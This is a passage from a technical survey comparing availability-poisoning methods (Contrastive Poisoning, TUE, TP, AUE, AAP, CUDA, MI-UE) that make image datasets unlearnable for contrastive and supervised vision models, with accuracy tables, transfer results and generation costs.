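MoCo and BYOL send one view through the main encoder and the other through the momentum encoder. Normal training doesn't pass gradients through the momentum encoder, because its parameters follow the main encoder's by averaging. An attacker who reuses ordinary training code will therefore lose half of the information about the noise. Write the two outputs as

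$$z_q = f_{\theta_q}\big(t_1(x+\delta)\big), \qquad z_k = f_{\theta_k}\big(t_2(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\theta_q$ belongs to the main encoder and $\theta_k$ to the momentum encoder. The noise $\delta$ appears in both, so the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial z_q}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_q} + \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}$$

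Ordinary code keeps only the part of the gradient with $z_q$. He, Zha and Katabi keep both parts and call this the dual-branch scheme. The attacker still updates $\theta_k$ by averaging, and uses the extra gradient only to change the noise.

They tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 by making each MoCo and BYOL poison with and without the second part. Sample-wise MoCo poison reduced a MoCo victim's accuracy to 74.8% without the second part and to 55.1% with it. Sample-wise BYOL poison reduced a BYOL victim's accuracy to 79.9% without it and to 59.6% with it. For class-wise poison, adding the second part lowered the victim's accuracy by about ten points in both tests.

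The dual-branch poison was stronger in all twelve pairings compared, including those where the victim used a different method from the attacker, by 6.5 to 20.3 points. He, Zha and Katabi attribute this to the noise now being able to disturb the momentum encoder's output as well. That is probably not the whole explanation, because SimCLR has no momentum encoder, yet the sample-wise MoCo poison reduced its accuracy to 54.9% with both parts of the gradient and only to 65.9% with one. Perhaps the full gradient produces noise that is better at making two views match, whichever encoder handles them.

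### Results against a known method

In the main experiments the attacker knows which contrastive method the victim uses, and makes the poison with the same one. Attacker and victim both use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. The attacker poisons every training image. The victim trains for 1,000 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for 200 on ImageNet-100, and then fits a clean probe. The resulting accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, were:

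| Dataset and victim | Clean images | Random noise | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8 | 90.1 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3 | 61.0 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
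| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

Random noise with the same limit lowers accuracy by at most about five points, so most of the damage comes from the optimisation. On CIFAR-10, sample-wise poison reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9%, compared with 81.5% under adversarial poisoning. That is still well above the 10% that guessing would give. Accuracy fell least, by about 21 points, on ImageNet-100, the dataset closest to realistic photographs, where He, Zha and Katabi tested only SimCLR.

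Class-wise poison is more effective than sample-wise poison against BYOL but less effective against SimCLR and MoCo, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that SimCLR and MoCo use negatives and BYOL does not. With negatives, an encoder that has learned the class marker can still lower the loss by learning the content of the pictures. With BYOL, learning the content does not lower the loss further. He, Zha and Katabi do not discuss this pattern, and three methods are too few to establish it.

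A class-wise poison can evidently damage contrastive training if the attacker optimises it for that purpose. It carries information only about the class, yet it lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 24 points. This suggests that reliance on class information doesn't by itself explain why supervised poisons fail against contrastive learning. Class-wise noise is still less effective than noise that differs from image to image.

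### Damage on other datasets

A company that trains an encoder on scraped images may use it for a different task, with its own clean labelled images. A poison that only confused the classes of the scraped dataset would not prevent this. He, Zha and Katabi therefore took SimCLR encoders trained on poisoned data and fitted probes on clean data from other datasets.

The poison damaged features that are useful on other datasets. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise poison reached 16.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.2% for an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset with 5,000 labelled training images, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 43.1%. The class-wise poison did less damage, with accuracies of 28.7% on CIFAR-100 and 58.4% on STL-10.

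The effect was weaker when ImageNet-100 was the poisoned dataset. Sample-wise poison lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10. These losses of 13 to 14 points are smaller than the 21 points lost on ImageNet-100 itself. A classifier with 68% accuracy on ten classes may still be useful, so owners of larger photographs should expect the poison to degrade an encoder without making it useless.

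### Transfer between contrastive methods

Usually the attacker has to guess which method the victim will use. He, Zha and Katabi made six poisons for CIFAR-10, one sample-wise and one class-wise with each of the three methods, and tested every poison on all three victims. The last column gives the accuracy of a victim who tries all three and keeps the best, in per cent:

| Poison | SimCLR victim | MoCo victim | BYOL victim | Best of the three |
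|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise, made with SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise, made with MoCo | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise, made with BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Class-wise, made with SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Class-wise, made with MoCo | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Class-wise, made with BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 | 61.8 |

Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR did the most harm to a single victim, but it is the worst choice against a victim who can switch methods. Training with BYOL instead restores accuracy to 85.4%, less than seven points below the clean result. Class-wise noise made with BYOL limits accuracy to between 57% and 62% for all three methods.

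He, Zha and Katabi had expected that sample-wise noise might fit one method too closely because it has so many free values. When they plotted the class-wise noise from the three methods, they found similar chessboard-like patterns, which may be why class-wise noise transfers so well. Class-wise noise made with MoCo or BYOL harmed SimCLR about seven points more than class-wise noise made with SimCLR itself, so matching the victim's method is not always best.

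Two other groups repeated the sample-wise attack and found the same weakness. Liu and colleagues made the poison with SimCLR and measured 38.7% accuracy for a SimCLR victim, but 78.7% for MoCo and 87.3% for BYOL. Wang and colleagues, who trained the probe on poisoned images, measured 38.7%, 69.3% and 79.5% for the same three victims. The original claim that one poison works against every contrastive method therefore depends on how the attacker made the poison, and it is largely false for sample-wise noise made with SimCLR.

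### Why momentum encoders might resist better

On CIFAR-10, even the best poison for each victim left MoCo and BYOL about ten points more accurate than SimCLR. He, Zha and Katabi conjecture that the momentum encoder is responsible, though they did not test this directly. Their reasoning is that noise only has to make two views look alike to one encoder in SimCLR, while in MoCo and BYOL the views have to match after passing through two encoders with different parameters, which is a stricter requirement.

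The momentum encoder averages roughly the last $1/(1-m)$ versions of the main encoder, which gives an idea of how different the two are. In the experiments, MoCo used $m = 0.99$, which averages over about 100 training steps, or one pass over CIFAR-10. BYOL used $m = 0.999$, or about ten passes. Sample-wise noise damaged BYOL less than MoCo, which fits the conjecture, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

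The re-tests included SimSiam, which is a better comparison because it resembles BYOL in having a predictor and no negatives but runs both views through the same encoder. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the SimCLR poison left BYOL at 87.3% but reduced SimSiam to 39.1%. Wang and colleagues measured 79.5% for BYOL and 29.2% for SimSiam. The lack of negatives therefore cannot explain BYOL's resistance to this poison, and the momentum encoder is the most obvious remaining difference.

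Other results show that a momentum encoder gives little protection once the attacker accounts for it. With a poison made using BYOL, MoCo had lower accuracy than SimCLR in experiments by both Liu and colleagues (38.4% vs. 47.2%) and Wang and colleagues (32.7% vs. 39.3%). On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues reduced MoCo's accuracy to 5.6% with a poison made for MoCo, and SimCLR's to 8.6% with one made for SimCLR. The conjecture therefore seems to explain why SimCLR-made noise transfers badly, but it is doubtful that MoCo and BYOL are more robust in general. Varying $m$ while keeping everything else fixed would test this more directly.

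### Transfer between networks

The victim's network matters far less than its training method. He, Zha and Katabi made poison with SimCLR and ResNet-18, then tested it on SimCLR victims with four other networks. Sample-wise noise reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 49.1% on ResNet-50, from 93.5% to 48.4% on DenseNet-121, from 89.4% to 42.6% on MobileNetV2 and from 88.3% to 35.1% on VGG-19. These drops range from 44 to 53 points, compared with 47 for ResNet-18. Class-wise noise transferred about equally well, with final accuracies between 61.6% and 71.6%.

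An attacker can therefore use a small network to generate the poison and doesn't have to guess which network the victim will train. However, all five networks tested are convolutional, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Supervised victims and the need for labels

Class-wise Contrastive Poisoning also works against supervised learning. Poisons generated with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.2%, 10.0% and 10.1% respectively, about the level of guessing. This effect has little to do with the contrastive loss, since a supervised model can use any class-specific pattern to predict the label.

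Sample-wise noise has almost no effect on a supervised victim. Liu and colleagues measured accuracies between 93.5% and 93.8% for poisons made with the three methods, compared with 94.6% on clean data. Supervised contrastive learning also reached about 94%. A collector who has labels for images with sample-wise noise can therefore avoid the attack by training an ordinary classifier.

Wang and colleagues obtained 94.5% accuracy for supervised learning with noise made using SimCLR and MoCo, but only 11.0% with noise made using BYOL. The 11.0% is so close to the class-wise results that they may have used class-wise noise for BYOL alone. If so, their low accuracies for BYOL noise on CIFAR-10 are not evidence about sample-wise poison, and Liu and colleagues' result would be the only sample-wise test of the momentum encoder.

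He, Zha and Katabi conclude from the supervised results that theirs is the strongest indiscriminate attack and the only one that works against contrastive learning. Later comparisons do not support the second claim. Wang and colleagues found that sample-wise SimCLR poison lowered SimCLR's accuracy only about three points more than untargeted adversarial poisoning did, and that self-ensemble protection lowered it slightly more than either. The original study found a gap of more than 36 points between Contrastive Poisoning and adversarial poisoning, but it used a clean probe, and the type of probe affects the results for adversarial poisoning much more than those for Contrastive Poisoning.

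The class-wise form requires the attacker to know the class of every image, both to add up the gradients and to decide which pattern to add to each image. He, Zha and Katabi acknowledge this limitation and point out that earlier availability attacks also assumed labels. A hospital with diagnosed pathology slides can meet this requirement, but a platform with millions of unsorted photographs might not, and would then have to use sample-wise noise, which transfers less well and does not degrade supervised learning.

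Shared patterns are also easier to remove. Liu and colleagues note that a collector can average the images of a class, which blurs the pictures together but preserves the common noise, and then subtract that noise from each image. They therefore studied only sample-wise poisons.

### What the attack costs

He, Zha and Katabi took 8 to 12 hours to generate the noise for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 on four TITAN Xp GPUs, and 20 to 30 hours for ImageNet-100 on four of the more powerful Tesla V100s. Training the victim model on the same machines took 8 to 10 hours for either CIFAR dataset and 15 to 20 hours for ImageNet-100, so poisoning a dataset takes somewhat longer than training on it once.

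Later measurements also show that Contrastive Poisoning is slow to generate. Wang and colleagues needed about 48 hours on a single RTX 3090 for the SimCLR version. Liu and colleagues needed 39.4 hours for the BYOL version on an Nvidia DGX A100, compared with 0.2 hours for error-minimising noise and 0.6 hours for adversarial poisoning. Most of the difference comes from contrastive training, which requires large batches and many passes over the data.

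An owner who releases a fixed dataset once can accept two days of computing. That computing time is a more serious problem for a platform that receives new photographs every day, because each photograph needs its own sample-wise noise, and the algorithm produces that noise only as part of a long joint optimisation over whole batches. The platform could in principle add a class-wise pattern directly to new images of the same class.

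## Attacks built to defeat supervised and contrastive training together

Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR leaves supervised accuracy at about 94% on CIFAR-10, while error-minimising noise disrupts supervised training but not contrastive training. A data owner who wants to stop both needs a single perturbation that works against each and changes no colour value by more than 8/255.

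Adding error-minimising noise to contrastive noise does not defeat both supervised and contrastive training. Liu and colleagues tried two mixtures on CIFAR-10. In one, they added the two noises at half the limit each, and in the other, they combined them at full strength and clipped the result to the limit. Both mixtures reduced supervised accuracy to about 16%, but BYOL still reached 91.7% with the half-strength mixture and 89.1% with the clipped one. Liu and colleagues suggest that each noise acts like random noise on the other because two unrelated models produced them, and that the interference weakens the contrastive noise more.

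### Worst-case accuracy as an objective

Suppose an owner adds noise $\delta$ to every image, and a collector trains on the result both a supervised classifier $f_\delta$ and a contrastive encoder $g_\delta$ with a linear probe $h_\delta$. Wang and colleagues write the owner's problem as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max\Big(\Pr\big[f_\delta(x) = y\big],\ \Pr\big[h_\delta(g_\delta(x)) = y\big]\Big)$$

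where $x$ is a clean test image and $y$ its label. The maximum stands for the collector's choice of whichever training method works better, and the owner tries to make even that choice a bad one. The probe trains on poisoned images, since this collector has no clean copies.

As with the purely supervised problem, attackers optimise simpler losses instead. Researchers score the results by worst-case accuracy over a list of training methods. Wang and colleagues use supervised learning, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam.

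Wang and colleagues prefer the maximum accuracy across victim methods to the average, because a strong effect on one method can distort the average. When they tested Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, supervised learning reached 94.5%, although the average across the five victims was 62%, which suggests substantial protection.

Worst-case accuracy depends on which training methods are tested. Adding a method can raise it but never lower it, so a study that tests few methods will tend to report a stronger attack. The measure also assumes that the collector can tell which trained model is best. This requires some clean labelled images for testing, though a few hundred would probably be enough.

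### Transferable Unlearnable Examples

Ren and colleagues developed Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) as an early attempt to defeat supervised and contrastive training together. They kept the contrastive objective and added a term that groups the noise by class, so that a supervised classifier can learn from the noise instead of the image content.

The extra term compares distances within and between classes. For each class $k$ with $n_k$ images, let $c_k$ be the average of the noise on those images. The spread of the class and the distance between two classes are

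$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k}\|\delta_i - c_k\|_2, \qquad d_{i,j} = \|c_i - c_j\|_2$$

With $M$ classes, the term averages the ratio of spread to distance over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

Suppose the noise in each of two classes lies on average one unit from its class centre, and the centres are two units apart. The ratio is then 1. If the spread within each class halves and the distance between the centres doubles, the ratio falls to 0.25, and even a linear classifier should separate the two classes of noise easily.

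The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\ f_\theta(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are random augmentations and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the class term. Ren and colleagues alternate between two steps, as in Contrastive Poisoning. The encoder step uses only the contrastive loss, because $\mathcal{L}_S$ does not contain the encoder's parameters. The noise step lowers both terms. The resulting noise has a pattern common to each class, with variations from image to image.

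Ren and colleagues compared TUE with Contrastive Poisoning, using the same contrastive method for the attacker and the victim. Accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, were:

| Contrastive method | Poison | Supervised, CIFAR-10 | Contrastive, CIFAR-10 | Supervised, CIFAR-100 | Contrastive, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Contrastive Poisoning | 92.9 | 47.8 | 72.2 | 16.7 |
| SimCLR | TUE | 10.7 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
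| MoCo | Contrastive Poisoning | 92.6 | 44.2 | 71.6 | 18.7 |
| MoCo | TUE | 10.1 | 63.4 | 1.1 | 23.6 |
| SimSiam | Contrastive Poisoning | 93.5 | 30.4 | 71.8 | 4.6 |
| SimSiam | TUE | 10.0 | 35.6 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

The class term reduces supervised accuracy to chance. It also weakens the attack on contrastive models, by about five points or less in five of the six comparisons and by 19 points in the sixth, MoCo on CIFAR-10.

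TUE inherits the poor transfer of Contrastive Poisoning, so tests in which the attacker and victim use the same method overstate its strength. When Wang and colleagues tested other pairings on CIFAR-10, BYOL reached 79.5% accuracy on TUE noise made with SimCLR and 84.3% on noise made with SimSiam. Noise made with MoCo was more effective, holding victims to 60.1% at most. Supervised contrastive learning also gets around TUE, reaching 84.2% accuracy in a test by Liu and colleagues.

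Unlike most optimised poisons, TUE noise still works when an owner moves it from one image to another, because its class term does not depend on the images. Ren and colleagues tested this by shuffling the noise among images of the same class in CIFAR-10. Supervised accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7% with error-minimising noise but stayed between 10% and 12% with all three versions of TUE. TUE noise also remained effective when each image received noise from a different class.

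Ren and colleagues then added CIFAR-10 noise to a ten-class dataset of photographed house numbers. Supervised accuracy was about 10% or 11% with TUE and 27.6% with error-minimising noise. If the new dataset has more images or classes, the owner can create extra noise by taking weighted averages of existing noise, either within a class or between two classes. Reusing noise in this way could spare a platform from repeating the optimisation for each new photograph. However, they tested reuse only against supervised training, and the contrastive part of the noise may depend more on the image it was made for.

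### Transferable Poisoning

Liu and colleagues worried that the two parts of TUE noise interfere with each other. Noise that forms clear class clusters tends to be low-frequency, varying smoothly across the image, while Contrastive Poisoning's noise is high-frequency, changing sharply from pixel to pixel. Adversarial poisoning also uses high-frequency noise, and it ruins supervised training even though its noise does not separate neatly by class. They therefore combined adversarial and contrastive poisoning in Transferable Poisoning (TP).

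TP exists in two versions with different recipes. The version of October 2023 uses two networks, a fixed classifier trained on clean images and a contrastive encoder that trains alongside the noise. Each round has three steps:

1. Adjust the noise so that the classifier assigns each image to a chosen wrong class.
2. Train the encoder on the noisy images with a contrastive loss.
3. Adjust the noise again, this time to lower the encoder's contrastive loss.

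On CIFAR-10, this version had a worst-case accuracy of 32.6% across supervised learning, supervised contrastive learning, SimCLR, SimSiam and FixMatch, a method that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. These tests did not include MoCo or BYOL, which use a momentum encoder. When Wang and colleagues tested the same recipe on them, accuracy was 54.1% for MoCo and 61.8% for BYOL, so the original figure is a poor guide to how well the attack works against such methods.

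The version of June 2024 replaces both halves of the recipe. Error-minimising noise takes the place of adversarial noise, and alignment and uniformity take the place of the usual contrastive loss. The two objectives share a backbone $b$, the main part of the network, which feeds a classifier head $s$ and a contrastive head $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{b,\,s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(s \circ b;\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

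$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{b,\,c}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(c \circ b;\ x+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(c \circ b;\ x+\delta)$$

The default weight is $\lambda = 1$. Training alternates between the objectives for 300 rounds, and each objective updates the noise in five steps of 0.8/255 per batch. Alignment and uniformity describe the features of contrastive encoders in general, so noise based on them may be less specific to a single method than noise based on InfoNCE.

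Liu and colleagues tested these choices separately on CIFAR-10. The "two networks" design keeps error-minimising noise but gives each objective its own network, and the "adversarial noise" design also replaces the supervised half with adversarial poisoning. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Victim | Clean images | Two networks | Adversarial noise | Shared backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94.6 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
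| Supervised contrastive | 94.8 | 84.1 | 32.0 | 41.7 |
| SimCLR | 91.2 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 |
| BYOL | 92.0 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 38.6 |
| MoCo | 91.4 | 47.4 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| SimSiam | 90.6 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Worst case | 94.8 | 84.1 | 56.5 | 41.7 |

The shared backbone gives a worst-case accuracy of 41.72%, about half the figure for separate networks. Liu and colleagues argue that it steers the noise in a direction that serves both objectives. They also argue that adversarial noise, which raises a loss, conflicts with contrastive noise, which lowers one. However, the shared backbone protects less well against ordinary supervised learning, where accuracy rises to 37.3%. An owner who expects the collector to choose the best training method should accept that tradeoff.

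The result is not very sensitive to the settings. Giving alignment three times the weight of uniformity lowered the worst case to 39.3%, and the reverse raised it to 46.0%. Taking five noise steps for the contrastive objective and three for the supervised one raised the worst case to 43.6%, perhaps because the linear probe is a supervised classifier, so weakening the supervised part of the poison harms it less. Noise made with ResNet-18 also transferred to four other convolutional networks, with worst cases between 42.6% and 44.9%.

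The 2024 version did more damage on datasets with more classes. In its worst case, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 16.5%, compared with 75.6% for clean data. The corresponding figures were 4.6% and 63.1% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 9.3% and 75.4% on MiniImageNet.

### AUE and AAP

Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive loss. They noticed that when a supervised network trains with the strong augmentations of contrastive learning, its InfoNCE loss falls along with its classification loss, and they proved a bound linking the two losses in a simplified model. This agrees with the estimate that an encoder can achieve most of the reduction in SimCLR's loss from a class marker alone. Noise that works against a classifier trained with these augmentations might therefore also work against a contrastive encoder.

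Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE) apply this idea to error-minimising noise:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(\pi(x+\delta)),\ y)\big]$$

The only change to the formula is $\pi$, a random combination of cropping, flipping, colour distortion and greyscale conversion. On CIFAR-10, the attacker runs 60 rounds, each time training the classifier for one pass over the data and then updating the noise on every image five times, with new augmentations at each step. Each image's noise changes about 300 times, compared with about 3,000 in Contrastive Poisoning.

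Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP) trains a classifier $f^*$ on clean images with the same kind of augmentation and then holds it fixed. The targeted form solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f^*(\pi(x+\delta)),\ y+1)\big]$$

where $y+1$ is the next class in the list, so every image acquires features of the wrong class. The noise takes 250 small steps. The untargeted form instead raises the loss for the correct label. Wang and colleagues used it only on CIFAR-10 because making untargeted noise is unstable.

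A single number $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the augmentations. In the February 2024 version of their study, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 reduced SimCLR's accuracy on AUE-poisoned CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 52.4%. Stronger augmentation also raised supervised accuracy slightly, and too much could weaken the poison, so they chose 0.6 for AUE and 0.4 for AAP on this dataset.

Strengthening the augmentation used to make error-minimising noise, while keeping the loss and labels the same, lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 31 points. Weak augmentation therefore explains a large part of why this supervised poison fails against contrastive learning. It may not explain all of the failure, since Contrastive Poisoning limited SimCLR to 38.7% in the same experiments.

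Wang and colleagues also strengthened the three main operations separately. SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Operations strengthened when making the noise | AUE | Targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| Greyscale | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Colour distortion | 79.4 | 52.9 |
| Cropping | 88.7 | 44.9 |
| Colour distortion and greyscale | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| Cropping and greyscale | 56.2 | 42.2 |
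| Cropping and colour distortion | 87.7 | 44.8 |
| All three | 52.4 | 39.1 |

AUE's effect on SimCLR depends mostly on greyscale conversion. SimCLR's accuracy was 61% or lower against every version that included the conversion and 79% or higher against the rest. Stronger cropping alone even weakened the poison. Greyscale conversion probably helps because error-minimising noise can mark a class by small differences between the colours, which the conversion erases, so an attacker who includes it gets a marker that does not depend on colour. Wang and colleagues emphasise frequency instead, arguing that greyscale conversion suppresses smooth, low-frequency patterns and the noise has to become finer to survive it.

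Cropping matters more for AAP, and greyscale alone changes almost nothing. Adversarial noise may already be fairly robust to the loss of colour, since it reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.3% even without stronger augmentation. The two supervised recipes apparently fail against contrastive training for somewhat different reasons.

Wang and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy over the five training methods, with poisoned probes. The results, in per cent, were:

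| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Mini-ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 77.4 | 53.5 | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 53.8 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 44.0 | 42.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Self-ensemble protection | 42.8 | 28.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
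| TUE, made with MoCo | 60.1 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 48.4 | not tested |
| TP, 2023 version | 61.8 | 27.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AUE | 58.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 20.4 | 7.5 |
| AAP, targeted | 43.3 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 43.8 | 24.8 |
| AAP, untargeted | 35.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, the main evidence that the new attacks improve on older ones comes from untargeted AAP. AUE is weaker than ordinary adversarial poisoning, and targeted AAP does about as well as self-ensemble protection, an older method. Liu and colleagues later found both AUE and AAP to be weaker on CIFAR-10 than these results indicate.

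AUE's advantage appears on larger images and datasets with more classes. No training method exceeded 7.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100 poisoned with AUE, although Wang and colleagues tested no rival attack on that dataset. In experiments by He, Zha and Katabi, who used a clean probe, Contrastive Poisoning left SimCLR at 48.2% on ImageNet-100. Wang and colleagues attribute their strong results to the fact that their attacks avoid optimising a contrastive loss, which is difficult on large images.

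AUE and AAP do not depend on one contrastive method, so their effect varies less between SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL than the effect of poisons made with SimCLR. They also work against supervised contrastive learning, which reached 31.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AUE and 24.7% with targeted AAP, and against FixMatch, which reached 30.0% and 18.7%, respectively.

Changing the victim's network had a larger effect on untargeted AAP. Switching from ResNet-18 to VGG-19 raised supervised accuracy from 29.7% to 43.5% but lowered SimCLR accuracy from 32.3% to 18.0%. A collector would therefore get higher accuracy from supervised training with VGG-19, but from SimCLR with ResNet-18. Results for targeted AAP varied less. On four other networks, supervised accuracy ranged from 8.9% to 12.1% and SimCLR accuracy from 29.8% to 41.7%.

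All three attacks need most of the allowed noise, so an owner who wants less visible noise gives up much of the protection against contrastive training. With a limit of 4/255, SimCLR's accuracy recovered to 70.1% on AUE, 66.6% on targeted AAP and 59.8% on untargeted AAP. With a limit of 2/255, it reached at least 84.8% on each.

### CUDA and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning

CUDA, short for Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset, needs no trained network. The owner draws one small random filter $k_y$ for each class and releases

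$$x' = k_y * x$$

in place of each image $x$ of class $y$. The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues judge CUDA the most robust existing attack across supervised and self-supervised learning, but they call its effect on self-supervised learning underwhelming. Stronger filters make the attack more effective but blur the images more. Filtering can also darken the pixels at the edge of an image, which can help someone collecting the data detect the attack.

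Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP), their own method, addresses this trade-off by aiming to keep images closer to the originals without losing the class-specific signal. It came from a theoretical analysis of CUDA and, like CUDA, uses class-wise filters and no contrastive model. Owners who publish photographs for people to look at may care about image quality as much as a few points of accuracy.

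### The augmented mutual-information attack

Zhu and colleagues instead aim to make the features of a poisoned image carry as little information as possible about the features of the clean one. Mutual information measures this, but it is hard to estimate for feature vectors with many dimensions and even harder to optimise.

Their method, Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), therefore optimises cosine similarity. It makes the features of poisoned images from the same class more alike and those from different classes less alike. Under an assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mutual information that includes the term

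$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log \det \Sigma_y\big]$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the poisoned features in class $y$, a measure of how widely they spread. Packing each class tightly makes this term smaller. Separating the classes prevents all the features from collapsing to the same point.

MI-UE's goal of tight, well-separated classes resembles that of the class term in TUE. But TUE measures distances between noise patterns, whereas MI-UE measures similarity between the features that a network computes from the noisy images. MI-UE's noise can therefore look disorderly at the pixel level and still cause those features to group by class.

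MI-UE reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.95%, compared with 11.25% for TUE and 24.17% for error-minimising noise. An augmented variant for contrastive victims, A-MI-UE, reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.84%, compared with 56.32% for TUE. This 3.5-point improvement is modest, and AUE had already reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.4% two years earlier, though in different experiments. SimCLR is also rarely the collector's best choice. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, BYOL was the most accurate contrastive victim for twelve of the thirteen attacks.

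### Labels, computing time and new images

All of the joint attacks need labels, but Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning does not. Wang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 generation times on one RTX 3090 graphics card, and Liu and colleagues measured them on an Nvidia DGX A100. A dash means neither group measured the time on that machine.

| Attack | Labels | Model the owner trains | Hours, RTX 3090 | Hours, A100 |
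|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning | no | contrastive encoder | 48 (SimCLR) | 39.4 (BYOL) |
| TUE | yes | contrastive encoder | 8.5 (MoCo) | 2.2 |
| TP | yes | classifier and contrastive encoder | 16 (2023 version) | 15.6 (2024 version) |
| AUE | yes | classifier | 2.7 | – |
| AAP | yes | classifier | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| CUDA | yes | none | – | – |
| A-MI-UE | yes | network that supplies features | – | – |

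On the RTX 3090, AUE was about three times as fast as TUE, six times as fast as TP and 18 times as fast as Contrastive Poisoning. AUE and AAP also use less memory, because the classification loss works with batches of 128 images. On a single A800, a more powerful card, Wang and colleagues generated AUE noise for ImageNet-100 in about 12 hours and AAP noise in about 10.

The need for labels may limit these attacks more than computing time does. Wang and colleagues assume that the collector also has labels, for instance because each social media account supplies photographs of one person. An owner can use the same account names as classes. But if the collector sorts the pictures differently, say by object or place, a marker tied to the account no longer matches the collector's labels. The published tests use the same classes for the owner and the collector, so they do not measure how much protection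 would remain if the classes differed.

The owner of a growing collection also has to treat images added after the optimisation began. CUDA is the easiest to extend because it needs only one filter operation per image. AAP keeps its classifier fixed, so making noise for a new photograph takes 250 gradient steps. AUE and TP update the noise and the network together, which makes additions less convenient. An owner of large photographs who chooses AAP over AUE for this convenience gets weaker protection, since worst-case accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 24.8% with AAP and 7.5% with AUE.

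## Measurements and theory: what the poison does to the encoder

### The alignment shortcut

Low probe accuracy shows that a poison damaged the encoder, but not what the encoder learned instead of the image content. He, Zha and Katabi investigated this by tracking the alignment and uniformity losses on both poisoned and clean images while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 with class-wise Contrastive Poisoning. The alignment loss was low on the poisoned images but stayed high on the clean ones, and they concluded that the noise acts as a shortcut for alignment.

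They also measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two views of the same image. It was always close to 0 for poisoned images but could be as large as 1 for clean images, meaning the two feature vectors were at right angles. The encoder had learned to match views by the noise and often failed to match them without it.

The InfoNCE loss shows how much an encoder can gain this way. Take a temperature of 0.5 and 1,022 negatives, as in these experiments, and suppose that every negative has similarity 0. A positive pair with similarity $s$ then has the loss

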